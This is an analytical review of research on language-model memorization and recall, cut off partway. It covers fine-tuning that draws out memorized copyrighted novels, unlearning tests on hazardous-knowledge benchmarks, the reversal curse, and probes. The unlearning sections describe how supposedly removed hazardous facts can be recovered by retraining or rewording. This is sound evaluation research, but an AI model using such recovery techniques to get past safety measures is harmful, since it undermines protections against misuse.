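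The experiments covered 81 books. For 30 of them, the models trained on other books by the same author. For the other 51, by 32 authors, the models trained only on Haruki Murakami's novels. The Murakami experiment is more informative because an author may reuse phrases from one book to the next. Murakami's novels share only ordinary phrases with Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, so if a model trained on them reproduces a long passage of Atwood's novel, the wording must come from its earlier training or from the summary in the prompt.

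Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o followed the summaries but never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words from any of the books. Given a summary of the opening of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, it began "In a world where shadows play tricks on the mind". After training on Murakami, it reproduced 425 consecutive words of *The Handmaid's Tale* and 467 of *The Hunger Games*, as well as 1,256 separate passages of more than 20 words from *A Game of Thrones*. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue that novel from its opening, they found no matching block of 100 words or more. The two models may have memorized different amounts of the book, but the contrast suggests that a model's failure to continue a text on request is weak evidence that it hasn't memorized it.

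Liu and colleagues got nearly the same results when they repeated the experiment with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, brought out about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami's did. Much less of Atwood's novel came out when they fine-tuned the models on 5,736 stories written by a language model. GPT-4o's longest run was then 18 words, the same as before fine-tuning.

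Liu and colleagues infer that fine-tuning brings out memorized text when the fine-tuning data overlap with the pretraining data. Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the models' pretraining data, and the synthetic stories were not. But the novels and the stories also differ in style. Training on simple synthetic stories may teach a model to write simple prose, which would make it less likely to reproduce a literary novel. Fine-tuning on human novels published after the models' training ended would distinguish between these explanations. If those novels brought out as much memorized text as Woolf's, the overlap would not be necessary.

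### What a match of five words can show

The paper's headline result is that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books. This figure is a measure called book memorization coverage, the share of a book's words that a program marks as covered after checking 100 outputs for every excerpt. The program compares each output with the whole book and finds every run of at least five matching words. From these runs it removes any stretch of five or more words that also occurs in the prompt, then discards any remaining run shorter than five words and marks the rest as covered. A 100,000-word novel has about 25,000 outputs, and a word counts as covered if it is in a remaining run from just one of them.

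A five-word match is much shorter than the usual standard of 50 tokens, or about 38 words. Phrases such as "the other side of the room" occur in many books, and a model writing 25,000 outputs in the style of a novel will produce many such phrases by chance. Short matches can also add up to long blocks, because the program merges covered words from different outputs. For John Grisham's *The Client*, GPT-4o's coverage was 47.2 percent and the longest covered block was 66 words, but no single output reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt its prompt described.

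Liu and colleagues break coverage down by the length of the longest matching run that each covered word belongs to:

| Fine-tuning data | Average coverage | 5–9 words | 10–19 words | 20–49 words | 50 or more words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murakami (tested on other authors) | 48.5% | 76.6% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 5.6% |
| Other books by the same author | 35.2% | 89.8% | 6.7% | 1.8% | 1.7% |

In the Murakami experiment, more than three quarters of the covered words belong only to runs of fewer than ten words. Runs of 50 words or more account for 5.6 percent of the covered words, which is about 2.7 percent of an average book. In the same-author experiment, runs of that length account for about 0.6 percent of an average book.

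These averages hide large differences between books. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9 percent of *Coraline* in runs of 50 words or more, and 43.6 percent each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 41.6 percent of *Sapiens* in such runs. This is extensive copying by any standard in the field. GPT-4o's coverage of Han Kang's *Human Acts* was 25.4 percent, but its longest run from a prompted excerpt was 15 words, which is little evidence that it has memorized the novel.

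Even when coverage is high, a user would need a copy of the book to pick out the matching runs and put them in order, because they are scattered over thousands of outputs and mixed with text that is not in the book. The researchers also needed the book to write the prompts.

### What the summaries give away

Some short matches may come from the summaries in the prompts. These summaries keep the characters' names and follow the order of the original sentences. On average, a summary contains 57 percent of the proper nouns in its excerpt and about a fifth of the other meaningful words. A capable model could combine these words into phrases that happen to match the book.

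The rule that removes overlaps with the prompt catches only some of these cases. In the printed example from *Coraline*, the summary and the novel both contain "Miss Spink and Miss Forcible", so the program would not count that phrase. The summary also lists three dogs as "Hamish, Andrew, and Jock", while the novel has "names like Hamish and Andrew and Jock". If a model wrote the novel's version, the program would count all seven words as memorized, because the extra "and" leaves no five consecutive words that match the summary, even though the summary supplied all three names.

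Liu and colleagues tested whether more revealing summaries led to longer matches. Across 73,170 combinations of an excerpt and a model, they correlated four measures of overlap between summary and excerpt with the length of the longest match in the outputs. All the correlations were between -0.09 and 0.09, which is good evidence that the summaries do not explain the long matches. The test used only the longest match for each excerpt, so it has little bearing on the five-word matches that make up most of the coverage.

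They also estimated how much coverage arises by chance. Average coverage was 0.9 percent when they compared 30 of the books with unrelated books, and 11.1 percent when they compared the same 30 with text that fine-tuned models had written from summaries of unrelated books. The second figure is higher than the 7.4 percent that GPT-4o scored before fine-tuning, when it had summaries of the right books. Fine-tuning on novels apparently makes a model's prose match novels in general, so some of the increase over the original GPT-4o does not come from memorizing a particular book. The synthetic stories similarly raised GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3 to 19.4 percent without making its longest run any longer.

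Neither chance estimate measures how much the summaries reveal, because both compare a book with text about other characters and events. A matched comparison using summaries of novels published after the models' training, such as *The Secret of Secrets* for GPT-4o, would measure this. The coverage of the new novels could then be subtracted from the coverage of the old ones. Without that baseline, coverage of 35 or even 48 percent is hard to interpret.

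The long runs are much harder to attribute to the prompt or to chance. A summary half as long as its excerpt can't contain the excerpt's full wording, and chance matches become rapidly less likely as they get longer. Among runs of more than 20 words, 39.9 percent of GPT-4o's, 21.1 percent of Gemini's and 14.3 percent of DeepSeek's came from a different part of the book than the one summarized in the prompt. The summaries in these cases described other scenes, so they could not have supplied the wording. One excerpt from Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different prompts.

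Some of the paper's other evidence for memorization is weaker because it depends on coverage. The three models' coverage scores for the same books correlate at 0.90 or higher, which Liu and colleagues attribute to shared training data. But all three models received the same summaries, and a phrase that is easy for one model to guess is probably easy for the others too. Coverage also correlates with a book's popularity on Goodreads, at 0.70. Memorization could explain this, but popular books may also use more predictable language. Even before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's coverage was 13.4 percent for Colleen Hoover's bestseller *It Ends with Us*, compared with 4.4 percent for Octavia Butler's *Kindred*.

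### The same model at three stages

Companies don't release the base models behind GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so nobody outside can check what those models could reproduce before post-training. Meta has released both versions of Llama 3.1 405B. Liu and colleagues measured a set of books in the base model, in the post-trained model, and in the post-trained model after fine-tuning on Murakami:

| Stage of Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage |
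|---|---|
| Base model | up to 92.0% |
| Post-trained model | 10.5–24.5% |
| Post-trained model fine-tuned on Murakami | 49.7–80.3% |

The base model's covered blocks were up to 2,680 words long. After post-training, coverage was close to the chance level the researchers measured for other models. Fine-tuning on Murakami's novels restored much of the coverage, although they don't contain the text of the test books. The pattern was the same for two French novels, even though all the fine-tuning data were in English.

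The simplest explanation is that the weights held the text at all three stages and post-training only made the model less likely to produce it. If post-training had erased the text, training on another author's work could not have put it back. The figures have the same problems as the coverage measure, but the changes are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them all.

The experiment does not show that post-training suppressed copyrighted text in particular. An assistant that receives a summary will usually write its own version of the scene, and once its first sentence differs from the book's, the book's later sentences become improbable. Fine-tuning on Murakami teaches the model to answer such prompts in the prose of a published novel. That change alone might be enough for the model to produce text it has stored.

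### Facts that training was supposed to remove

The same question arises with unlearning, which developers might use on information about biological weapons or on private data. After unlearning, the model answers questions about the targeted facts badly, either because the facts are gone or because it no longer produces them. A common test is to retrain the model briefly on those facts and see how quickly it recovers them. But retraining can teach the model a fact again, and there is no clear rule for how quick a recovery has to be to show that the fact was still stored.

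In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) distinguished stored facts from newly taught ones by splitting the facts a model was meant to unlearn into two groups. They retrained the model on one group and tested it on the other. They chose facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. If retraining on the first group also restores the second, the retraining can't have taught those facts, so the weights must still have held them.

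Their definition of successful removal is strict. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, then the final weights should give no clue to which year is correct. With θ for the original weights, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the correct answer, the condition is

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here, I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another. Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger measure accuracy on the second group of facts instead. High accuracy means the weights still contain the information, while low accuracy is weaker evidence that they don't.

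The researchers mainly tested Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods. One trains the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability, another trains it on wrong answers, and the third, called RMU, disrupts the network's activations when the unwanted subject comes up. The facts came from a list of twentieth-century events, a general knowledge test called MMLU, and a test of hazardous knowledge called WMDP, from which they removed questions with overlapping information. In each run, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. They used ordinary sentences for the unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the retraining and testing.

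The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the second group after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88 percent with every unlearning method, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. If the original model scored 80 percent, the unlearned one would score at least 70 percent. The rate slightly overstates how much the model recovered, because guessing among four options already gives 25 percent accuracy, or a recovery rate of 31 percent in this example, but 70 percent accuracy is still far above guessing.

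Retraining restored much of the model's accuracy on the list of events even when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on other knowledge fell to 25 percent. They also tested a method designed to make a model harder to fine-tune. After trying a wider range of training settings, they recovered about as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

The test depends on the two groups of facts being independent. Deeb and Roger checked this with invented people and random birth years. They trained a model that had never seen these birth years on the first group and tested it on the second. Its best accuracy was 31.2 percent, only a little above guessing. The researchers chose the training settings with the highest accuracy on the test questions, which makes scores somewhat too high, but because the best score was so close to guessing, the effect here could not have been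 more than a few percentage points.

The invented birth years also produced the one clear exception to the 88 percent result. Llama 3 had no information about these people, so Deeb and Roger first taught it the birth years by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them. RMU again left most of the information recoverable. With the other two methods, the recovery rate was below 35 percent, which is close to guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, though they tried only one set of fine-tuned facts. Many tests of unlearning, including the one Schwarzschild and colleagues ran with invented authors, use facts that researchers have just taught the model. Such tests may overstate how well unlearning works on what a model learned in pretraining.

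Deeb and Roger also tested the method on information that was certain to be in the weights. They taught the model random birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98 percent of the questions correctly. They then ran the unlearning only on the second half, so the layers trained on the birth years did not change. Accuracy fell to 35 percent on the birth years they tried to remove and was 82 percent on those they tried to keep. Retraining raised accuracy on the removed birth years to 83 percent. The method can therefore find facts even when only some of the birth years are hidden. It might still fail if each fact were hidden in a separate part of the network, because training the model to produce some facts would then not help it produce the rest.

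Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used training data even further from the removed information. They tested RMU and another method, LLMU, on WMDP and on a new set of biology questions, and found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored the earlier performance. Unrelated data can't teach a model the answers to biology questions. In some cases, rewording a question or putting five solved examples before it raised accuracy more than tenfold without any training.

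Feng and colleagues object that some tests of unlearning may supply the information they seem to recover. This objection is much weaker against a test on independent facts. It is also much weaker against the Murakami experiment, which uses long passages of text.

### Measuring in bits what fine-tuning adds

Testing on independent facts shows whether fine-tuning brought out something the model already had, but not how much the model learned from the fine-tuning data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure that amount in bits.

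The measure compares how well a model predicts the answers during its first pass through the training data with how well it predicts new answers at the end. The procedure records the cost of each training answer in bits (2 bits for a probability of 1/4, for example) just before the model trains on it. For n examples, the excess description length is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode the i-th training answer, and L_test is the average number needed, after training, to encode an answer to a new question of the same kind. Each training answer adds to the total the number of bits it needed beyond that average.

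Suppose three models each train on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options, and all of them start by guessing, at 2 bits per answer. The first already has the ability and needs only 20 examples to start using it, after which each answer costs 0.2 bits. The second lacks the ability and improves steadily, from 2 bits at the start to 0.2 at the end. The third gets random answers, so it has nothing to learn that would help with new questions:

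| | Cost of the training answers | 1,000 × final test cost | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability already present | 236 bits | 200 bits | 36 bits |
| Ability learned gradually | 1,100 bits | 200 bits | 900 bits |
| Random answers | 2,000 bits | 2,000 bits | 0 bits |

The first two models have the same scores before and after training, so comparing their accuracy would not distinguish them. But their excess description lengths differ by a factor of 25.

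The case of random answers is one of the paper's toy models. A network can memorize random answers if it is trained on them enough times, but this doesn't help it with new questions, whose answers are also random. The excess description length is therefore zero on average, however long training lasts. It can even be negative if the model becomes overconfident and does worse than guessing on new questions. This case is useful for checking an experiment, because a clearly positive result with shuffled answers would point to a mistake in the setup.

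Donoway and colleagues use another of their toy models to explain why bringing out an ability can take so little data. A model may already have many abilities, so that the data only needs to indicate which one a task calls for. Choosing one of 1,024 equally likely abilities takes 10 bits (log₂ 1,024), which ten well-chosen yes-or-no examples could supply. They go too far when they claim that the mutual information between a yes-or-no answer and the underlying rule can exceed the answer's entropy. A single surprising answer can rule out many possibilities, but on average a yes-or-no answer can't provide more than one bit.

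Donoway and colleagues expect elicitation and teaching to produce different patterns in the number of bits a model gains from fine-tuning. When fine-tuning brings out an existing ability, the total should be small compared with the improvement, and the number of bits per example should fall as the dataset grows. When it teaches a new ability, the total should be large, and the number per example may rise at first, because the model has to learn several parts of the task before it can handle new questions. Learning the answer format can blur this difference, because a model may gain many bits early on just by learning to begin with "The answer is". They therefore recommend counting only the bits for the answer itself.

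They also preview experiments with Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a model trained on simple stories, in which they taught a model multiplication before fine-tuning it on a related task. Learning multiplication first reduced the information needed from fine-tuning by a factor of about 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation. This is more convincing than comparing different tasks, because the researchers controlled whether the model had the skill. They also fine-tuned small sets of added weights, a common way to save computing power. Performance began to decline at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight when the model already had the ability, and at more than 1 bit when the ability was new.

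A small excess description length does not by itself prove that the model already had an ability. A model could also learn a new rule from a few examples if the rule is simple, such as always choosing the third option. The result also depends on the training method, since a poorly chosen learning rate can make a model slow to use an ability it already has. Donoway and colleagues warn that excess description length measures improvements in prediction, not knowledge or understanding.

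The measure also misses individual facts that fine-tuning teaches. Suppose a model trains on the birth years of 628 invented people until it can recite them all. It still can't predict the birth years of other invented people any better than before, so the excess description length is about zero. Similarly, if a model trained on one novel until it could recite it, the measure would count what the model learned about predicting other novels but leave out nearly all of the memorized wording.

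## If a fact cannot be drawn out, is it missing from the model?

A model that gives a wrong answer may never have learned the fact, or it may have stored the fact but failed to produce it for that question. Encoding means storing a fact in the weights, and recall means being able to produce it when asked in various ways. Failures of either kind lead to wrong answers, so an accuracy score can't distinguish them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by asking 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

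### Ten questions about one fact

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. To test encoding, Calderon and colleagues gave a model the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, to continue. They also gave it the same text with a question in place of the unfinished sentence. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article. In two direct questions, worded differently, they asked which bassist helped form Love and Money. In two reverse questions, they asked which band Paterson helped form. The last four of the ten prompts are multiple-choice versions of these four questions.

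They collected eight responses to each question and had another model grade them. With c correct and i incorrect responses, the grade of a question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

A model encodes a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two questions that include the article. It knows the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four questions without the article. The researchers tested knowledge both with and without reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering. They tested encoding only without reasoning.

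The results place each fact in one of five knowledge profiles. In direct recall, the model completes the article with Paterson's name and gets all four questions right immediately. In recall with thinking, it completes the article but gets all four questions right only after reasoning. In a recall failure, it completes the article but misses at least one question even after reasoning. In an encoding failure, it can neither complete the article nor get all four questions right. The rarest profile is inference without encoding, in which the model can't complete the article but gets all four questions right after reasoning, perhaps by working out the answer from other facts.

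### What the models stored and what they recalled

The table gives the share of facts in each profile for five of the models. Gemma 3 is a family of small open models from Google:

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
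| GPT-4.1 | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 4.1% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98 percent of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95 percent. Without reasoning, however, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about a quarter of the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 about a third. Reasoning let models trained to reason recall 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

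Calderon and colleagues' figures suggest that larger models are better at recalling the facts they have encoded. Gemma 3 1B directly recalled 6 percent of its encoded facts, and the 27B version recalled 47 percent. Calderon and colleagues conclude instead that larger models store more but don't necessarily recall better, because recall failures became more common as Gemma 3 grew. But recall failures make up a larger share of all facts in the larger model mainly because it has encoded so many more facts that it could fail to recall.

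Part of the gap between encoding and recall also comes from the definitions. A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions, but knows it only if it passes all four recall questions. If a model had an independent 90 percent chance of passing each question, with or without the article, it would encode 99 percent of the facts and know only 66 percent. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it matters for the headline figure. Among the facts that GPT-5 had encoded, it passed both direct questions for 82.9 percent, both reverse questions for 74 percent and all four for about 65 percent. The direct questions ask for the same answer as the encoding test, so they show the effect of removing the article most clearly. By that measure, GPT-5 failed to recall 17 percent of the encoded facts, about half of the headline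 figure.

### Could the article give the answer away?

A capable model might guess the missing name from the context in the encoding test, which averages about 100 words. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by selecting answers that are hard to guess. They told the model that built the test to reject cases such as a passage saying the airline Airlink is "based in Johannesburg", where anyone could add "South Africa". Further checks removed almost two thirds of the candidates. The encoding test also excludes reasoning, which makes it harder for a model to work out an answer in steps.

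The selection rules still allow facts that a model could guess. Their examples of excellent choices include "tennis player" to complete a sentence that introduces Liam Broady as a British professional. A model with no information about Broady would sometimes get this right.

A matched comparison using articles about events after a model's training ended would show how often guesses succeed. Calderon and colleagues report no such control, but we can calculate how often guesses would have to succeed to change their conclusion. GPT-5 failed the encoding test on 4.7 percent of the facts. If it can guess half of the facts it hasn't stored, then it hasn't stored 9.4 percent of the total, and lucky guesses explain at most 4.7 of the 34 percentage points of facts counted as encoded but not recalled directly. If it can guess 80 percent of the facts it hasn't stored, then it hasn't stored 23.5 percent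 of the total, and lucky guesses could explain more than half of the 34 points.

Guessing seems unlikely to succeed as often as 80 percent of the time, since Gemma 3 1B passed the encoding test on only 14.3 percent of the facts, and that figure includes any it had really stored. Larger models are better at guessing, so this comparison doesn't rule out a rate that high for them. But the main result would hold even with a moderate amount of guessing.

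Failing the encoding test doesn't prove that a fact is missing either. The test uses the wording of one Wikipedia article, and a model may have learned the fact from other text. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that some cases of inference without encoding may involve encoded facts that their test missed.

### Correct answers among the probable tokens

Researchers can also look for unrecalled facts by checking whether the right answer was among the model's most probable tokens. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, asked models short questions and allowed them to answer "unsure". Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which one of the k most probable tokens matches the correct answer. On questions about the most popular entries in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B answered 9.8 percent correctly, but its Hits@100 was 90.5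 percent. Tao and colleagues conclude that models have far more factual knowledge than their answers show.

The measure counts a token as a match if it shares any three consecutive characters with the correct answer. "Christ" would match both "Agatha Christie" and "Christchurch". Llama 3 splits the year 1975 into "197" and "5", so "197" would match every year of that decade. False matches occur even at k = 1, where only the top token is checked. The paper reports a Hits@1 of 17.2 percent for this model on DBpedia, well above its accuracy, so many of the matching tokens must have begun wrong answers.

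Tao and colleagues don't report how often matches occur by chance. If one token in 50 matched the answer by coincidence, at least one of 100 tokens would match 87 percent of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), close to the reported 90.5 percent. For five tokens, the figure would be only 10 percent. The paper's detailed results give a Hits@5 of 48.3 percent, which coincidence alone could explain only if about one token in eight matched. That rate isn't impossible, because the most probable tokens are not random, and a question about a year, for example, brings up other years. The researchers could measure the chance rate by comparing the probable tokens for each question with the correct answer to a different question of the same type.

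*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), which introduced the LAMA test, used a similar ranking but avoided partial matches by counting only the answer itself. A high rank can still come from general knowledge. A model that gives Seattle as the capital of Washington state may rank Olympia second because it has stored the right answer, or because it ranks several cities in the state highly.

In a more direct test, Tao and colleagues blocked "unsure" and similar tokens, then had the model continue from the most probable remaining token. Accuracy rose from 9.8 to 13.6 percent for Llama 3 8B and from 11.2 to 23.0 percent for Llama 3 70B. With "unsure" available, the 70B model had therefore missed about half of the questions it could get right. Some of the added correct answers may be lucky guesses, but even counting those, the gains are small compared with a Hits@100 of around 90 percent.

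### Biographies of invented people

When a model learns facts from the web, nobody outside the developer knows exactly what text it learned them from. Allen-Zhu and Li (*Physics of Language Models*, 2023) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography has six sentences, giving the person's birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. One invented person, Anya Briar Forger, studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked for Meta.

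After this training, the researchers fine-tuned the model to answer questions about half of the people, such as which company Anya worked for, then asked it the same kinds of questions about the other half. As in Deeb and Roger's test of unlearning, the fine-tuning did not include the tested facts, so correct answers had to come from the earlier training.

With one biography per person, the model learned the text almost perfectly. Given the preceding words of a biography, it predicted the first token of each fact with more than 99 percent accuracy. Yet it answered only 9.7 percent of the questions about the other half of the people. The result depended heavily on how the biographies varied:

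| Biographies of each person in the training data | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, in a fixed order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Repetition did not have the same effect. A model with 682 million parameters still failed after training on the single biographies 1,350 times, and a range of fine-tuning methods also failed.

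If Anya's employer always follows the same four sentences about her, the model can learn to predict "Meta" from those sentences without linking it to her name. A question that contains only her name then doesn't bring out the employer. Birth dates support this explanation. They always came directly after the name in the fixed-order biographies, and the model got 33 percent of them right, a far higher share than for most other facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same pattern in the model's activations.

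The facts were in the weights, since the model could reproduce them in the biographies. It would probably have named Anya's employer if prompted with the start of her biography. The experiment shows that a fact can stay hidden even after fine-tuning on other facts of the same kind. The same could happen in Deeb and Roger's test, so low accuracy there would not prove that unlearning had removed the facts.

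The model also did better when its original training included the questions about half of the people. It then answered 86.6 percent of the questions about the other half, even when the training data had only one biography of each person. Giving only some people varied biographies also improved answers about the rest, apparently because the varied text teaches the model to connect facts with names in general.

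Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results from a follow-up with 20 million people and a model with 1 billion weights. Later researchers have adopted the invented biographies as a standard tool. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses them because no fact in them follows from another. It treats varied wording as necessary for a model to learn facts and not just text. *Facts in Stats* (2025), a study of training data diversity in a similar artificial setting, also describes varied exposure to each fact as a condition for recall.

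### Rare facts

The biographies may explain why models have trouble with obscure subjects. A fact about a famous person appears online in many wordings and orders, while a fact about an obscure person may appear in only a few. So a model could learn the text about an obscure person and still be unable to answer questions about it.

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones. The gap between rare and popular facts was about four times as large in recall as in encoding. A lack of capacity to store rare facts doesn't explain most of the leading models' errors on this set, though researchers had usually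 interpreted such errors that way. But every fact in the set comes from Wikipedia, which developers tend to include in training data, so facts from less prominent sources may really be missing.

The comparison doesn't show that varied wording causes the difference. Page visits are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data, and they don't measure how many ways people have worded it.

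### Facts in reverse

A model may also recall a fact in one direction but not the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 wordings that kept the same order. The model gave the right name for 96.7 percent of questions in the trained direction, such as who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When the question gave the name and asked for the description, accuracy was 0.1 percent. When the model had learned a fact with the name first and was then given the description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name.

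Berglund and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but for the pairs it got right, it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time, even with ten tries. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. GPT-4 easily reversed a fact given in the prompt, so it did not lack the necessary logic. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from controlled experiments, in which the failures largely disappeared when the training data contained both orders.

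Calderon and colleagues argue that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of their 13 models, but in multiple-choice form the reverse questions were about as easy as the direct ones, or easier. The researchers infer that models store the connection in both directions and can recognize an answer they can't produce.

This inference is weak because a multiple-choice question contains the answer. If the question asks which band Paterson helped form and the options include Love and Money, the model can recall that Paterson was Love and Money's bassist, which requires only the original direction, from band to bassist. We would therefore expect good performance on multiple-choice questions whether the model had stored the fact in one direction or both.

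Experiments that change the training method give some evidence that models store the two directions of a fact separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models given ordinary next-token training almost never answered correctly in the untrained direction. Two methods of training models to fill in blanks raised accuracy on invented celebrities to 45.0 and 86.4 percent. Accuracy fell back to zero when the blanks never covered the name that the reverse question asks for, so the models apparently had to be trained to predict each side of the fact from the other. Measurements of the models' activations also suggest separate storage, although the researchers looked only for simple, linear connections between the two directions.

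Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a 1-billion-weight model's success on reverse questions from near zero to 50 percent by changing the fine-tuning data (*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*). The failure is therefore not a fixed limit of models that predict text from left to right.

If models store the two directions of a fact separately, some of the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues report are storage failures. Their encoding test covers only the direction in the article, so it can't show whether the reverse is in the weights. The larger models failed only the reverse questions for 40 to 50 percent of the facts that they encoded but did not know without reasoning.

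### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. In GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. But a model can reach a correct answer by reasoning without recalling the fact itself. A model with no record of where the band Oasis first played might infer that it was the Boardwalk club, because Oasis came from Manchester and new Manchester bands often played there.

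Calderon and colleagues considered three ways reasoning might help: it might make responses more varied, so that one of them is right by luck; it might let the model infer the answer from other facts; or it might help the model recall the fact itself. They reject greater variety as the main explanation for models trained to reason, because these models became more consistent and got more questions right in nearly all of the eight tries. Gemma 3 models prompted to reason step by step instead became more likely to get at least one response right but less likely to get most of them right.

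Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts that models could not recall directly, but at most 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. The researchers treat this difference as evidence against inference, along with the fact that the questions require only one step. They acknowledge that inference could produce part of the difference, since a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. The comparison group is also small, as Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40 facts.

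A model could plausibly answer reverse questions by combining recall and inference. If asked which band Paterson helped form, it could list Scottish bands and check the bassist of each. It would answer correctly using facts stored in the original direction, and the profile would still be recall with thinking.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how reasoning helps. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on one set of factual questions rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent, and on another from 45.7 to 55.4 percent. A single copy of the sentence helped less. The repeated sentence contains no facts or arguments, so the improvement must come from the extra computation the network does while processing it. On the first set, the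 benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens.

The content of the reasoning helped too. Gekhman and colleagues took the facts the model had written while reasoning, removed statements that gave the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning turned off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. In one case, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal until it had a list of the first nine.

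These extracted facts came from the model itself, so they added no outside information. They may still have contained the answer, because the researchers removed only statements that linked the answer to the question and left other mentions of the answer in place. Even a list without the answer can narrow the choice, as Cao and colleagues found when they blanked out answers in passages about a subject. A model that sees nine kings in order only has to continue the list. The list cues recall, and continuing it is simpler than answering the original question.

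Reasoning can also lead a model away from the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each reasoning text. On the first set of questions, 41.4 percent of the answers were correct when all the facts were true, compared with 26.4 percent when at least one was false. Harder questions could explain part of this gap, but a smaller gap remained between responses to the same question. A wrong answer after reasoning is therefore also weak evidence that a fact is missing, because the model may have stored the fact and then written something false that made another answer more probable.

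## Do a model's inner activations hold answers that it never gives?

A model that answers wrongly, even after reasoning, may still have information about the right answer in its activations. Each layer computes thousands of numbers for every token, but the model outputs only one token at each step, so some of that information never affects the text. Researchers look for it with probes and, more recently, with language models trained to describe activations in words. Because both tools are themselves trained, an answer they appear to find in the activations can instead come from their own training, just as an optimized prompt can supply the answer it appears to elicit.

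### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads one kind of information from activations. To build one that detects right answers, researchers collect questions with right and wrong answers and label each pair. They run every pair through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and record the activation at one layer and one token, often the last token of the answer. This activation is a vector h of several thousand numbers. The simplest probe turns it into a probability:

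P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, w·h is the sum of each number times its weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until right answers get high values and wrong answers get low ones. The researchers then test the probe on new questions. This kind of probe is called linear, and it can do little computation of its own because it only adds up weighted numbers.

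### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

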